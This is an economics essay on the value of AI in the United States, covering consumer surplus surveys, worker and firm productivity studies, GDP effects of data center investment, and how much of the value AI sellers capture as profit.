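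Multiplying the March median by users and months gives $16 billion a year, but that isn't the total consumer gain, although Stevenc81 treats it as the total for anyone who trusts the median over the mean. The three imaginary users above would need $355 between them, while three times their median is only $150. The median shows what a typical user would lose without AI. Revenue is a total, so it should be compared with what all users would lose together, which has to be calculated from the mean.

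The low median is still a sign that a few people determine the total. About 270 people saw the $500 offer, and 12% of them, or about 33, refused it. Counting each refusal as exactly $500 adds $60 to the monthly average and $83 billion to the national total. That total would be about $255 billion if they had all required $1,000, and about $91 billion if they had refused without thinking and valued AI only as much as the median user does.

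The cap also matters because the area under the curve of refusals has no limit when β is below 1, so the mean keeps growing as the cap rises.

| Cap on monthly valuations | Mean | National total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the published estimate) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The cap is described as conservative because some people evidently value AI at more than $500 a month. That is fair, but the fitted curve overstates value near $500, since it has 18% of users refusing that amount when only 12% did. If refusals fell in a straight line from the fitted 24% at $200 to the observed 12% at $500, the mean would be about $118. The survey is good evidence that the total is at least tens of billions of dollars, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the figure is nearer $100 billion or $250 billion.

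### Saying and doing

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and the $500 was imaginary, so refusing it had no consequences. Some of the earlier experiments on Facebook and smartphone cameras had real stakes. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economist's blog, notes that participants in those might really have had to go without, and supposes that the AI estimate came from something similar. But the 2026 paper lists hypothetical answers as a limitation and leaves a check against real behavior for future work. It argues that any bias is probably the same in each survey, which makes the changes between surveys more reliable than the levels.

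Researchers can put real money at stake when they ask people what AI is worth to them. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold access at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. The bid didn't affect the price, so participants did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them. Someone who valued the assistant at £5 but bid £2 would miss out if the cost were £3. If they bid £10, they might have to pay £8.

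That experiment measures willingness to pay, which is usually lower than willingness to accept. People dislike losing what they have, and a student with $50 to spare can turn down $500 but can't offer it. Stevenc81 cites a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell, which found that willingness to accept averaged about seven times willingness to pay. Dividing the Stanford total by seven leaves roughly $25 billion, though an average over many kinds of goods may not apply to chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose willingness to accept because users already have the tools, so it makes sense to ask what they would lose without them. Willingness to pay is the better measure for an investor who wants to know how much companies could charge.

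Two of stevenc81's other objections are weaker. The first is that about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users decline to pay $20 a month, although the average valuation in the survey is six times that. But those users can keep the free version, so the $20 buys only what the paid version adds. The median American user also values AI at less than $20. The second objection is that people could fall back on search engines and Wikipedia. They could, but the survey question covered only AI tools, so a sensible respondent would already have taken those alternatives into account.

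The sample may matter more. People who answer online surveys for money are probably keener on technology than most, and 56% of this group had at least a bachelor's degree. Valuations showed no clear link to having a degree, so the share of graduates may do little to distort the average. Frequency of use was most strongly linked to valuation, with regular users' median $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users'. If regular users are overrepresented on Prolific, the average is too high for the country. The number of users is also uncertain. For use at work, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* shows adoption falling in one recent survey and rising in two others.

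Even truthful answers can overstate a product's value if people use it mainly because others do. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment in which many college students used platforms that they wished didn't exist. A student might likewise demand $200 to give up AI while classmates keep it, and much less if everyone stopped together. Embarrassment, by contrast, can make people understate their demand. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, tested five uses on 1,989 Americans, from office help to romance, and concluded that stigma led people to understate their interest in the more personal ones.

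It is unclear whether using a one-month period makes the estimate too high or too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that losing AI for a year might be worse for people than losing it for twelve separate months. But people with a year to adjust would find other ways of doing things, and a ban that starts tomorrow gives them no time for that.

### Work use

Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and their median valuation was $9.10 a month higher than that of otherwise similar users. Part of that gain belongs to their employers. Suppose an employee saves ten hours a month with AI and the firm gets $300 of extra work from it. If the employee would want $300 to give up AI because the job would become harder or riskier, adding the two figures counts the same benefit twice. If the employee keeps five of the hours as free time, some of the employee's $300 is a separate gain.

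The survey can't separate the value of AI at home from its value at work, because respondents gave one answer for all their uses. A researcher could ask separately about giving up AI in each setting. Until someone does, the $172 billion overlaps with estimates of what AI adds to firms' output, so adding them would count some value twice.

### Evidence from browsing

Researchers can also measure the gain by looking at how people spend their time. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used web browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to classify 160,000 websites as productive (such as search, education and job hunting), leisure or mixed. By the end of 2024, 16% of households had used ChatGPT.

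The researchers estimated the effects of adopting ChatGPT between 2022 and 2024 by using differences in how households browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites a chatbot can partly replace, such as Wikipedia and Quizlet, were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. Simply comparing users with everyone else would be misleading, because a person who loses a job may start using ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites. The estimate covers 42,886 households and holds age, income and region constant.

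Time on leisure sites rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, while time on productive sites didn't change. In the half hour around a visit to ChatGPT, about 80% of browsing was on productive sites, so people were mostly not using it for fun. Blank and colleagues conclude that households finished their online chores faster and spent the time they saved on entertainment.

They then used a model to estimate how much faster. When households spend 10% more time online for other reasons, such as rain, leisure browsing rises by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%. Given how much leisure browsing rose, productive browsing should have nearly tripled. It stayed flat, and they attribute the gap to efficiency gains of 76% to 176%.

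The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The margin of error on leisure time runs from about a tenth more to about eighteen times as much. Under other assumptions the authors test, the efficiency gain falls as low as 1%. The headline range is also a scaled version of the true gain. Undoing the scaling with their middle assumption implies that productive tasks became at least thirty times faster, so an hour of research would take at most two minutes. That is plausible for some questions but not as an average. The data also leave out phone use and everything people do offline.

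The study gives no dollar figure, but it offers a way to check the survey. If an hour of free time is worth $20, the mean valuation of $124.50 corresponds to about six hours saved a month and the median to about 35 minutes, neither of which is implausible.

### Comparing the gain with revenue

A fair comparison of consumers' gains with revenue must cover the same country, users and year. Published comparisons usually fail on at least one of these. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they compare it with about $7 billion of American revenue at four companies, which sell to businesses as well as consumers. The 2026 paper compares American consumers' gain in early 2026 with worldwide consumer spending of $14.2 billion in 2025.

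Stevenc81 makes the opposite mistake by comparing a reduced estimate of consumers' gain with all American AI revenue, most of which comes from firms. Firms' spending should be compared with firms' own gains. At Anthropic, consumer revenue is at most the revenue from subscriptions, about a sixth of the 2025 total.

| Comparison | Consumers' gain | Revenue | Ratio | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2024 | $97 billion | $7 billion | 14 | revenue includes sales to firms |
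| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026 | $172 billion | $14.2 billion | 12 | different years; worldwide revenue |
| The same survey, 2025 only | $116 billion | $14.2 billion | 8 | worldwide revenue |
| stevenc81, 2026 | about $25 billion | $80–100 billion | about 0.3 | revenue is mostly from firms |
| stevenc81's 2025 gain, subscriptions only | about $20 billion | about $12 billion | 1.7 | gain reduced by rough corrections |

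The third and fifth rows make the closest like-for-like comparisons. The third uses worldwide revenue, which is larger than American revenue, so if the surveyed users answered accurately, their true ratio would be higher than 8. In the fifth, consumers gained more from AI in 2025 than they paid for it, even after stevenc81 heavily discounted the estimated gains.

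## Estimating what AI adds to productivity

Businesses pay for most AI, so much of its benefit should appear inside firms, as extra output or lower costs. Researchers can measure that gain for a single task by giving some workers AI and comparing them with workers who don't have it. For a whole firm, they rely mostly on what managers tell them, and for a whole economy, they have to calculate the gain.

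Economists use two measures of productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labor and capital. If a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers turn out 20% more bread per hour, labor productivity rises by 20%, but total factor productivity rises by less because the bakery is also using more equipment.

### Trials with individual workers

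*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their answers fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers a similar experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that technical-support chats like these are relatively long and complex, so the 15% gain may not apply to simpler chats.

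AI has also made programmers more productive in some trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2026) pooled three experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those who used an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error ran from about 6% to 46%.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They knew their code far better than a typical employee does, which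 left AI less to contribute. The two programming trials also used different measures, and a count of completed tasks can rise simply because programmers split their work into smaller pieces.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error include a 9% slowdown.

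METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Suppose AI saves a programmer one hour on each of four ten-hour tasks and eight hours on a fifth. The true saving is 12 of 50 hours, or 24%. If the programmer keeps the fifth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 4 of 40 hours, or 10%.

Asking workers directly avoids that problem, but the programmers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026 and found large self-reported gains. It asked how much more value they created with AI, because time saved can overstate the gain. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but nobody would have built it without AI because it wasn't worth days of work.

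### What firms report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms how AI had affected their business as a whole. Central banks helped run the surveys between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%.

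The executives chose one of five answers rather than giving a percentage, and the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. If the whole average came from the 11% of firms that reported any effect, those firms gained about 2.6% on average. That is far below the gains in most of the trials, partly because a firm does many things that AI doesn't speed up.

Light use is another reason, as the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, cite both surveys as evidence that use remains shallow even where many firms report some. Estimates of how many firms use AI also vary widely.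 Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of American firms used it, while the Census Bureau's survey put the share at 18% in December 2025. The Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks, and Yotzov and colleagues also counted robots and older kinds of machine learning.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.3% in the United States. They expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so roughly half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer employees. Executives in these panels have forecast their own sales and staffing accurately a year ahead, but they have no such record of forecasting AI's effects.

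Company accounts offer a partial check. Yotzov and colleagues matched British firms' answers to the firms' accounts and found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. But productive firms tend to adopt any new technology early, so the link doesn't show that AI made them more productive.

### From one task to the whole economy

Economists estimate the economy-wide gain with a simple rule:

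gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of all costs that AI affects × average saving on those costs

Suppose producing an economy's output costs $100, and AI affects $20 of that and cuts that $20 by a quarter. The same output now costs $95, so the original $100 can produce about 5% more. This calculation is a version of Hulten's theorem, and it works best when the changes are small.

A large gain on one task can add little overall if that task is a small share of total cost. The blogger Dubach cites monitoring of 250,000 programmers in which the median programmer wrote code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI halved that time, it would save about 5% of the week. To save much more, it would also have to speed up testing, meetings and planning.

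Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used four inputs:

- AI could speed up 19.9% of the work in the American economy, weighted by pay.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years.
- AI would cut the labor cost of the affected work by 27%, the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and 14% in an early version of the customer-support study.
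- Labor made up 53.5% of the cost of that work, and AI wouldn't reduce the rest.

The first two inputs give the share of work affected, 4.6%. The other two give an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying these two results gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought this might be too high because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, so he lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

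This was an early forecast, and later evidence bears on several of its inputs. The 23% came from a study of image-recognition systems, which firms often had to build themselves, whereas employees can start using a chatbot at once. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI by August 2025. The study behind the 19.9% also estimated that AI could speed up about half of all work once companies built software around the models. AI systems have since become much more capable. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Dubach reports a length of 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best models in early 2024 managed only minutes.

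The table shows the results of changing one input at a time and then three together. The 50% figures are assumptions to test the formula, since nobody has measured these inputs for 2026.

| Case | Work AI could speed up | Share of it that firms use AI for | Saving in labor cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Wider adoption | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
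| More capable AI | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Larger savings | 19.9% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7% |
| Smaller savings | 19.9% | 23% | 10% | 0.2% |

Each change roughly doubles one input, and together they make the result ten times as large, so forecasters disagree widely while using much the same reasoning. A gain of 6.7% over ten years is about 0.65% a year, which would be a big change for a rich country. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023, as cited by Yotzov and colleagues, that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth for a decade, or about 16% in all. To do that by saving time alone, AI would have to halve the hours spent on about 28% of all work. Fortune (2026) reported much lower official and academic forecasts, with extra total factor productivity growth of 0.1 percentage points a year from the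 Congressional Budget Office and 0.1 to 0.2 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model.

The formula has two weaknesses, one that can make its estimate too high and one that can make it too low. It assumes that firms can put the saved resources to use, but work often has bottlenecks. If AI writes code instantly and a human still has to review all of it, output is limited by how fast the reviewer works. The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Anyone who expects most of AI's benefit to come from research will think Acemoglu's method leaves out most of that benefit, whatever numbers go into it.

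### Growth from building data centers

Building data centers can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using them. News reports often say that AI is "driving growth" without distinguishing the two effects. Building adds to growth only while spending on it rises. If companies spend $800 billion this year and $800 billion next year, the spending adds nothing to next year's growth. The productivity gain from using AI lasts as long as firms keep using it, and a country can get it without building any data centers.

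Much of the building also takes place abroad, in chip and server factories. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding spending by households, firms and governments to exports, then subtracting imports. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data center using $75 million of imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million. Subtracting the imports only removes spending on goods that other countries produced, so the imports don't shrink the economy, although reports often call them a "drag".

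*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the boom's effect on GDP using the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that three-quarters of that was imported. In the model, this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes shareholders richer and so more willing to spend, raised the total to 0.6%. Higher interest rates in the model also hold back other investment, such as housing. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that in the third quarter, home-building investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

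Furman had earlier produced one of the most quoted figures on the other side. He calculated that the economy barely grew in early 2025 apart from investment in data centers and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His calculation excluded that investment but still subtracted the imports bought for it, so it made the rest of the economy look weaker than it was.

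Other estimates vary almost as widely. Peerlabs (2026) collected several for 2025, some of them second-hand. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) counted AI spending through several channels. For 2026, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported Soto and colleagues' estimate for the first quarter, when the economy grew at a 2.1% rate, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compared investment and imports in the third quarter. The highest recent figure comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

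| Estimate | Period | Added to US growth, in percentage points | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, in Peerlabs | 2025 | about 0 | after imports |
| Apricitas Economics, in Peerlabs | 2025 | about 0.2 | after imports |
| Oxford Economics | 2025 | 0.4 | several channels |
| MRB Partners, in Peerlabs | 2025 | 0.9, or 0.4 to 0.5 after imports | both versions |
| Rubinton and Patro, in Peerlabs | quarters of 2025 | 0.48 to 1.30 | before imports |
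| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | 0.73 | after imports, which took off at least 0.45 |
| Econbrowser | third quarter of 2026 | about 0 | computers and software, after imports |
| Slok, in EconoTimes | to November 2026 | 1.3 | AI-related investment |

Imports explain most of the spread in estimates. The rest comes largely from how economists define AI spending. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, showed this by calculating the contribution under several definitions. Software is the hardest category to classify. Companies produce most of it domestically, so including it raises the estimate, but they would have bought a lot of software even without AI. Furman counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend, a reasonable way to exclude ordinary purchases. His figure and the low after-import estimates are the better guide to how much the AI buildout itself has added.

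### Why gains may appear late

A firm usually has to train staff, move data into usable form and redesign jobs before it benefits from a new technology. Statisticians count a new building or a software purchase as investment, which is part of GDP, but they don't count most of this reorganization.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. For two years, five of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million a year. Measured labor productivity drops by 5%, although the five are building something useful. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new system raises everyone's output by 10%, bringing the total to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 16% that year, which overstates the true 10% gain by about as much as the earlier figures understated productivity.

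Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve*, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises. They estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official level if the unrecorded investment that went with computers and software had been counted. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier technologies of this kind lagged investment by years, so weak figures in 2026 wouldn't rule out large gains later.

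But the same argument can be used to excuse a failure. A firm that wastes two years on a useless redesign also shows a dip, and we can't tell the two cases apart by looking at output figures until the third year. Evidence that firms are reorganizing on a large scale would help, but the 1.5 hours a week that executives spend using AI doesn't suggest that this is happening.

### Gains that official statistics miss

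Some productivity gains from AI may never appear in official statistics. Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts a year at $1,000 each, and AI lets the same staff draft 150 and charge $700. Sales rise from $100,000 to $105,000. Statisticians who measure the fall in price correctly will record 50% more output, while those who assume that contracts still cost $1,000 will record only 5% more. This problem is common in services because statistical agencies often infer output from revenue.

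Quality improvements cause a similar problem. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that AI services often improve a great deal while their price stays the same, which standard price indexes may miss. They add that statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy. Existing surveys tend to lump AI together with other software, and many AI features come inside products such as search engines and office programs. Even a good record of purchases would leave out much of the change. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the steam engine. A table of inputs and outputs from that time would have shown more engines and more cotton but not the arrival of the factory.

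GDP excludes unpaid work, including household tasks that chatbots speed up and code that volunteers write with AI and give away.

These gaps don't prove that a large hidden gain exists. Statisticians also missed much of the benefit of smartphones and search engines, so unmeasured AI gains lower the measured growth rate only if they are larger than earlier unmeasured gains. Soto and colleagues mention that statistics can also record a gain under the wrong heading. If a firm uses AI to produce more, for example, statisticians may attribute the gain to its new computers rather than its better methods.

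### American productivity in 2026

In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). On December 8 it raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest in six years, because output had grown faster than it first estimated while hours worked didn't change.

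| Period | Growth in labor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, revised | 2.4% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

The last four rows, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), are more reliable than figures for a single quarter. Quarterly growth was only 2.1% in the spring of 2026, less than half the rate of the following quarter. Revisions can also be large. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and the growth in the last quarter of 2025 raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

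Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but part of that period came before generative AI was in wide use. Executives' reports of a 0.29% gain over three years would explain about 0.1 of the 0.8 points. Estimates based on time savings can be higher. Apollo (2026) charted the share of working hours that workers in each industry said AI saved them, on a scale from 0 to 3.5%. If the average were 1.5% and workers turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.5 points a year over three years. Some of that time probably went into longer breaks or better work that nobody charged for.

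The Apollo chart also shows that industries whose workers saved more time had faster productivity growth relative to their own past trends. Yet in February, a month after Apollo published the chart, Fortune quoted Slok as seeing "still no signs of AI in the incoming data". Furman thinks a small gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". After both comments, third-quarter productivity growth was revised to 4.9%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggested that the surge could explain why employers added few jobs while GDP grew fast. The surge could also partly reverse, as quarterly jumps often do.

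The construction boom probably didn't cause that jump, since by Econbrowser's figures AI investment and AI-related imports almost canceled out in the same quarter. Comparing industries is a better test. If AI were behind the faster growth, productivity should rise faster in finance, information and professional services, where AI can do more of the work. Soto and colleagues found in July that those industries were growing faster than construction or transport, but they had been for years, and the gap hadn't clearly widened.

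## How much of the value the sellers keep

The capture share is the part of the total value created that sellers keep as profit. It links estimates of what people and firms gain from AI to the earnings that investors expect. If AI creates $500 billion of value in a year and sellers keep 10%, they earn $50 billion. If the value then doubles but the share falls to 4%, they earn $40 billion, so sellers' profits can fall even as AI becomes more useful.

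Dividing revenue by value overstates the share of the value that sellers keep, because part of the revenue pays for electricity, staff and chip manufacturing. The 1,000 customers of the invented AI assistant save $12 million a year and pay $2.4 million, or 20%. Suppose the chipmaker sells the cloud company its chips for $4 million and spends $1 million making them, which is $200,000 for each year the chips last. The cloud company also spends $300,000 a year on power and staff, and the developer spends $600,000 on staff and research, so the real costs total $1.1 million a year. The total gain is then $10.9 million a year, of which the three companies keep $1.3 million, or 12%.

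| Yearly profit | At $200 a month | At $130 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $360,000 | −$480,000 |
| Cloud | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Chipmaker | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| All three | $1,300,000 | $460,000 |
| Share of the $10.9 million gain | 12% | 4% |

The price cut takes away about two-thirds of the sellers' combined profit, and the developer bears all the loss as long as it can pay its suppliers.

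### Nordhaus's estimate

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, estimates the capture share for new technology in general. Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital. They are named after Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that innovators earn high profits until imitators catch up.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something. In the first year the innovator keeps a fraction α of the saving as extra profit, and customers get the rest through lower prices. Each year after that, the innovator loses a fraction λ of the remaining profit to imitators and newer inventions, while the saving itself continues. If r is the yearly rate at which future money counts for less, a simplified version of the result is

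capture share = α × r / (r + λ)

Nordhaus used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of their productivity gains went into profits instead of lower prices. He put the share innovators keep at first (α) at about 7%, judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year (λ), and concluded that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain. The simplified formula gives the same answer when r is about 9%. For an invention that saves $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth.

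Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the value they created. The fallacy is that of an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and expects to get rich at the current price of gold, even though the price would collapse once others learned the trick. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's first paper, part of the dot-com bubble may have come from a similar mistake, with investors overestimating how much innovators could keep.

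The 2.2% is an average over the whole economy and more than fifty years, so it is a poor guide to any single firm. It covers both patented drugs and ideas that anyone could copy. It also includes productivity gains that nobody sells, such as a better way of arranging a warehouse, which lower the average. It leaves out the normal return on capital. A company that invests $100 billion and earns an ordinary 8% makes $8 billion a year but no Schumpeterian profit. AI companies are investing enormous sums, so their ordinary returns could be much larger than their Schumpeterian profit.

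### What pushes prices down

A seller can charge well above its costs only while customers have no equally good alternative. In AI that period is short. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize work by the research group Epoch AI showing that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of math, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

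Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. At the faster rate, a task that cost $100 at first would cost about $12 six months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before rivals match it.

The 13-fold fall is in the price buyers pay, but sellers' costs fall too. Suppose a task is worth $5 to the customer, and the seller charges $1 for it and spends 60 cents. The total gain is $4.40, of which the seller keeps 40 cents, or 9%. If both price and cost fall 13-fold, the seller still has a 40% margin, but its profit is about 3 cents and its share of the gain is 0.6%. To earn as much as before, it has to sell 13 times as many tasks or move to more valuable ones. AI developers' rapid revenue growth shows they have been doing both.

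Other estimates of the fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one math test and 3.2-fold on a second. Benchmarks leave out the cost of checking answers and redoing failed work, so the cost of a finished job probably falls more slowly.

Some of the price decline may come from companies selling at a loss, but most of it must come from cheaper computing and better models. A seller that went from a 40% margin to charging half its costs would cut its price only 3.3-fold, and could do so only once, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall comes to 169-fold over two years.

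Downloadable models, which anyone can run on their own or rented machines, limit prices even when the leading developers don't undercut one another. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. The strongest downloadable models, which need a server, were a few months behind in late 2026.

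Suppose a downloadable model could do $900 worth of the work that the $1,000 assistant does, for $30 of computing. The customer would gain $870 by using it, so the assistant's seller could charge at most $130. The developer in the table made a loss at that price, and here the price falls that low without any rival company having to make a profit.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the leading companies' models also become cheaper at any given level of performance. That helps those companies keep their customers, but they do so by charging less for the same work.

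Sellers also face pressure to lower prices when people use several tools. If one chatbot is worth $60 a month to someone and two are worth $70 together, the second adds only $10, and that person will cancel one if each costs $20. Each seller can therefore charge no more than what its product adds to the others. Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that loyalty to one vendor and long subscriptions have limited appeal when prices drop this quickly.

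### What lets sellers charge more

Scarce computing capacity has the opposite effect. A developer that cuts its price to win customers needs machines to serve them, and in late 2026 machines were hard to get. Sean (2026) reported in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all said in October that they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers signed contracts for it.

Much of the benefit of scarce computing goes to the owners of the machines. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 58% of its revenue, compared with 48% in the second quarter on Tully's figure for computing costs. Epoch AI may count slightly more costs than Tully, but the short-term contracts that Anthropic signed at high prices also suggest that the share rose.

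A lead at the frontier is worth most where mistakes are expensive. If an error costs a bank $10,000 and a better model lowers the error rate from 2% to 1%, the better model saves an average of $100 per task, and the bank will hardly care whether the model costs 50 cents or $5 per task. The lead is temporary, though, so a developer has to keep paying for new models to renew it.

Switching costs last longer. A firm that has connected an AI system to its records, tested it and trained its staff will need a good reason to start again. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud division AWS, as saying that customers want to run AI close to their data and that most of the data is already at AWS. This favors cloud providers more than model developers, because a firm can often replace the model and leave its data where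 it is. According to Sean, AWS's signed contracts had an average of 6.1 years left to run.

Habit has a similar effect among consumers, who tend to use whatever is already on the screen. Newton notes that Google can offer its model through search, and Microsoft through Office, at little extra cost. Such habits may do more to protect the two companies' existing profits than to create new ones.

The largest potential source of profit is selling to firms at a price based on the wages AI replaces. Suppose an AI agent does the work of an employee who costs $5,000 a month, using $200 of computing. If a firm paid $2,000 for the agent, as it might, the seller would keep $1,800 of the $4,800 gain, or 38%, far above Nordhaus's average. The employee's wage is the most the firm will pay, and how far the price falls below it depends on competition. A second vendor with an equally good agent could charge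 $1,500, and a third $1,000.

### Margins along the chain

Company accounts show which sellers are keeping the most now. The table gives operating income for the quarter ending in September 2026, or in late October for Nvidia. The figures come from NVIDIA, Nam (2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), 박 (2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*), Haranas and Anthropic's prospectus.

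| Company | What it sells | Operating income | Operating margin | Earlier margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | $77.5 billion | 67% | 63% a year before |
| SK hynix | memory chips | $62.8 billion | 80% | 47% a year before |
| TSMC | chip manufacturing | about $27 billion | 59% | about 42% in 2023 |
| AWS | cloud computing | $17.8 billion | 39% | 35% a year before |
| Google Cloud | cloud computing | $11.1 billion | 36% | 24% a year before |
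| Anthropic | AI models | −$0.6 billion | −3% | −4% in the first half of 2026 |

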